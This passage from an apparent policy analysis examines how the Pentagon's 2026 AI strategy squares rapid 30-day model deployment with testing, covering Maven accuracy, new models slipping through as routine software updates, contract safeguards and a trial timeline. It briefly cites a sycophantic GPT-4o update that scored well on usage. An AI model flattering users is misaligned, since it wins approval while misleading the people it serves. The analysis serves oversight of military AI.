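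They point to Project Maven, the military's image-recognition programme. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those results date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how the current system performs, but no later figures are public, even though Central Command used Maven to help select targets on a huge scale in 2026.

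Another of their examples is less convincing. In 2003, US Patriot batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had already been tested for decades, so more of the usual testing might not have prevented the shootdowns. The case is better evidence for testing how operators behave when the machine is wrong.

The critics also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop using a tool whose failures keep surprising them. The critics would instead save time on security authorisation, which can take 12 to 18 months. No official in a mid-2026 survey reported an authorisation that took less than six months. Kane and Chaudhry would give frequently updated models provisional security approval by default. They would still test separately whether each model does its job, compare it with human analysts,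 and repeat the adversarial tests for every new version.

Supporters of the strategy can reply that automated tests and feedback from the field do this work better than slow trials. By the time a year-long trial ends, the model it tested is out of date. Automated tests can run thousands of cases overnight on each new version, and thousands of users will soon find faults that one unit would miss in two weeks. Better simulators would also help. Ender's Foundry, one of the pace-setting projects, is meant to speed up the development of AI-enabled simulation, although its stated aim is to stay ahead of enemies who use AI, not to test new models. The reply is a strong argument against long, one-off trials, and DOT&E had concluded before the strategy that dedicated trials alone were inadequate for AI.

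It is weaker as a case for skipping trials. Automated tests catch only the failures someone thought to score. Field feedback is quick when failures are obvious. If the report-writing model crashes, the army will know within the hour. If it starts placing trucks at the wrong farmyard in 3% of reports instead of 1%, someone has to compare about 350 reports with the truth before an alarm goes off, as with the drone's site marks. In office work, that many checks could take an afternoon, because three million people are meant to have access to the department's GenAI.mil service. In combat, the truth may never be known. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in Operation Epic Fury were correct.

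Under the strategy, decisions about which AI tools to fund will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Use is easy to count, but people may use a tool because it is fast and agreeable, whether or not it helps the mission. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on a similar measure. Effect on missions is a better measure, but it takes longer to establish than a 30-day cycle allows.

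Field feedback can reasonably replace a trial when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but not when the first serious mistake is the harm that testing was supposed to prevent.

### How a new model can pass as a software update

A department that intends to test every new model must recognise when it has received one. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined this problem for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, which favours small, frequent releases.

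They worked through the planning of an imaginary system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They judged whether the rules gave the targeting system's team explicit guidance, partial guidance or none on each of five subjects. They rated the guidance explicit only for testing, and only because CDAO has published supplementary advice, which a team has to find for itself. They rated it partial for data, upkeep, human oversight, and cybersecurity and traceability.

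The weakness in upkeep matters most here. The pathway requires a plan for updates, but its core rules don't specify which changes to a model should trigger retraining, further checks or a new authorisation. Lugo and Davis warn of "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a material change to the model as an ordinary software update and skips the performance checks the change needs.

Suppose the drone's contractor delivers a release with new map symbols, a security patch and a new language model for the reports. The usual automated tests confirm that the program starts, the map loads and each report reaches the commander in the right format. The release passes because the new model's reports are well formed, but nobody has checked whether they still put the trucks in the right place. Similar tests would be adequate for the flight planner, whose routes follow from known rules about fuel,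 weight and weather. The January strategy may make releases like this one more likely, since it requires modular designs whose components contractors can replace "at commercial velocity".

The team might also struggle to undo the release. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record which data, weights and settings went into each version. Without that record, nobody can confidently return to an earlier version that worked.

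The study is limited because one analyst made all the ratings, the programme is invented, and the analysis stops at the planning stage. Its list of principal documents also omits the Pentagon's AI testing manual of December 2024, which requires programmes to set criteria for retesting. For a system like the drone's detector, the gap may therefore be narrower than the study found. It is just as wide for the report-writing model, because the manual excludes generative AI.

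Federal purchasing rules offer some protection. Memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, supports contract terms for:

- continued testing and monitoring after purchase;
- test data that the agency controls and that resembles real use;
- independent evaluation, with access to the vendor's system;
- control over updates, and a return to an earlier version if necessary;
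- performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment.

The army's contract could require the supplier to deliver any new language model separately, ensure that it matches the current model's accuracy on 500 withheld sightings, and keep the old model available for 90 days. The last term is the most useful safeguard against treating a new model as a routine update, because it applies whatever the supplier calls the release.

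The OMB terms help only if officials put them in the contract and have someone to run the tests. M-25-22 also doesn't say how much performance must decline before a model should be retrained. NSPM-11 calls for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, so for many military uses the OMB terms may be an example to follow rather than a binding rule. Buyers may also not be learning much from one another. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

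### What fits into 30 days

An ordinary security authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, so the army would miss the 30-day deadline before testing started. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, that wait would leave the army four to six releases behind. The strategy's criticism of the delay is understandable.

Suppose the army gets provisional security approval instead. In the estimate below, the user trial lasts two weeks, based on the Air Force's experiment in Las Vegas. The other figures are optimistic guesses.

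| Step | Days | What must be ready before the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Install the model on the military network and check its security | 5 | An agreement with the supplier, and computers to run the model |
| Run automated tests, including attacks | 3 | Withheld test cases and a way to score them |
| Try it with an ordinary unit | 14 | An approved test plan, a training area and available analysts |
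| Check the results and write the report | 5 | People who know what was really at each site |
| Decide, then install it for everyone | 3 | Minimum scores agreed in advance |
| **Total** | **30** | |

A real operational test can just fit within 30 days if the army has done all the preparation before the supplier publishes the model. That is feasible when a new version replaces an old one in the same job, because the test plan and the withheld test cases already exist. It is much less feasible for a new job, because testers first have to work out what could go wrong.

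The schedule has no slack, so if installation takes 12 days instead of 5, the trial shrinks to a week. The unit then checks 150 reports instead of 300, and if it finds no serious errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 2% on their rate instead of 1%. If the army drops the trial, 3,000 automated test cases with no serious errors would support a limit of 0.1%, but only for cases like those in the test set. The army would also have no evidence about how tired analysts use the output.

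There is also no time for repairs. If the trial exposes a dangerous fault on day 20, the supplier has to produce a corrected model, which is a new version with no test results. The army would have to repeat at least some of the steps for that version, and the 30 days would still count from the original release.

The number of models also makes it harder for testing to keep up. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI vendors on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every three months, there would be 32 a year, or one about every 11 days. Trials of 14 days each would take 448 days in total, more than a single unit could complete in a year. This assumes only one trial per model, and a model used for ten different jobs might need ten.

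The army could run the automated tests on every release and keep the full trial for dangerous uses such as the commander's reports. It could also install only every second release for those uses, which would halve the number of trials. But the model in service would then sometimes be seven months old, which the strategy says the department cannot accept.

Someone will also have to decide what to do when a test is unfinished on day 30. Keeping the old model for another week or two is usually the safe choice. But Hegseth's deputies receive monthly figures on deployment speed for the pace-setting projects, so they would soon see the delay, while they might not hear about a fault that testing hadn't caught until it had misled a commander.
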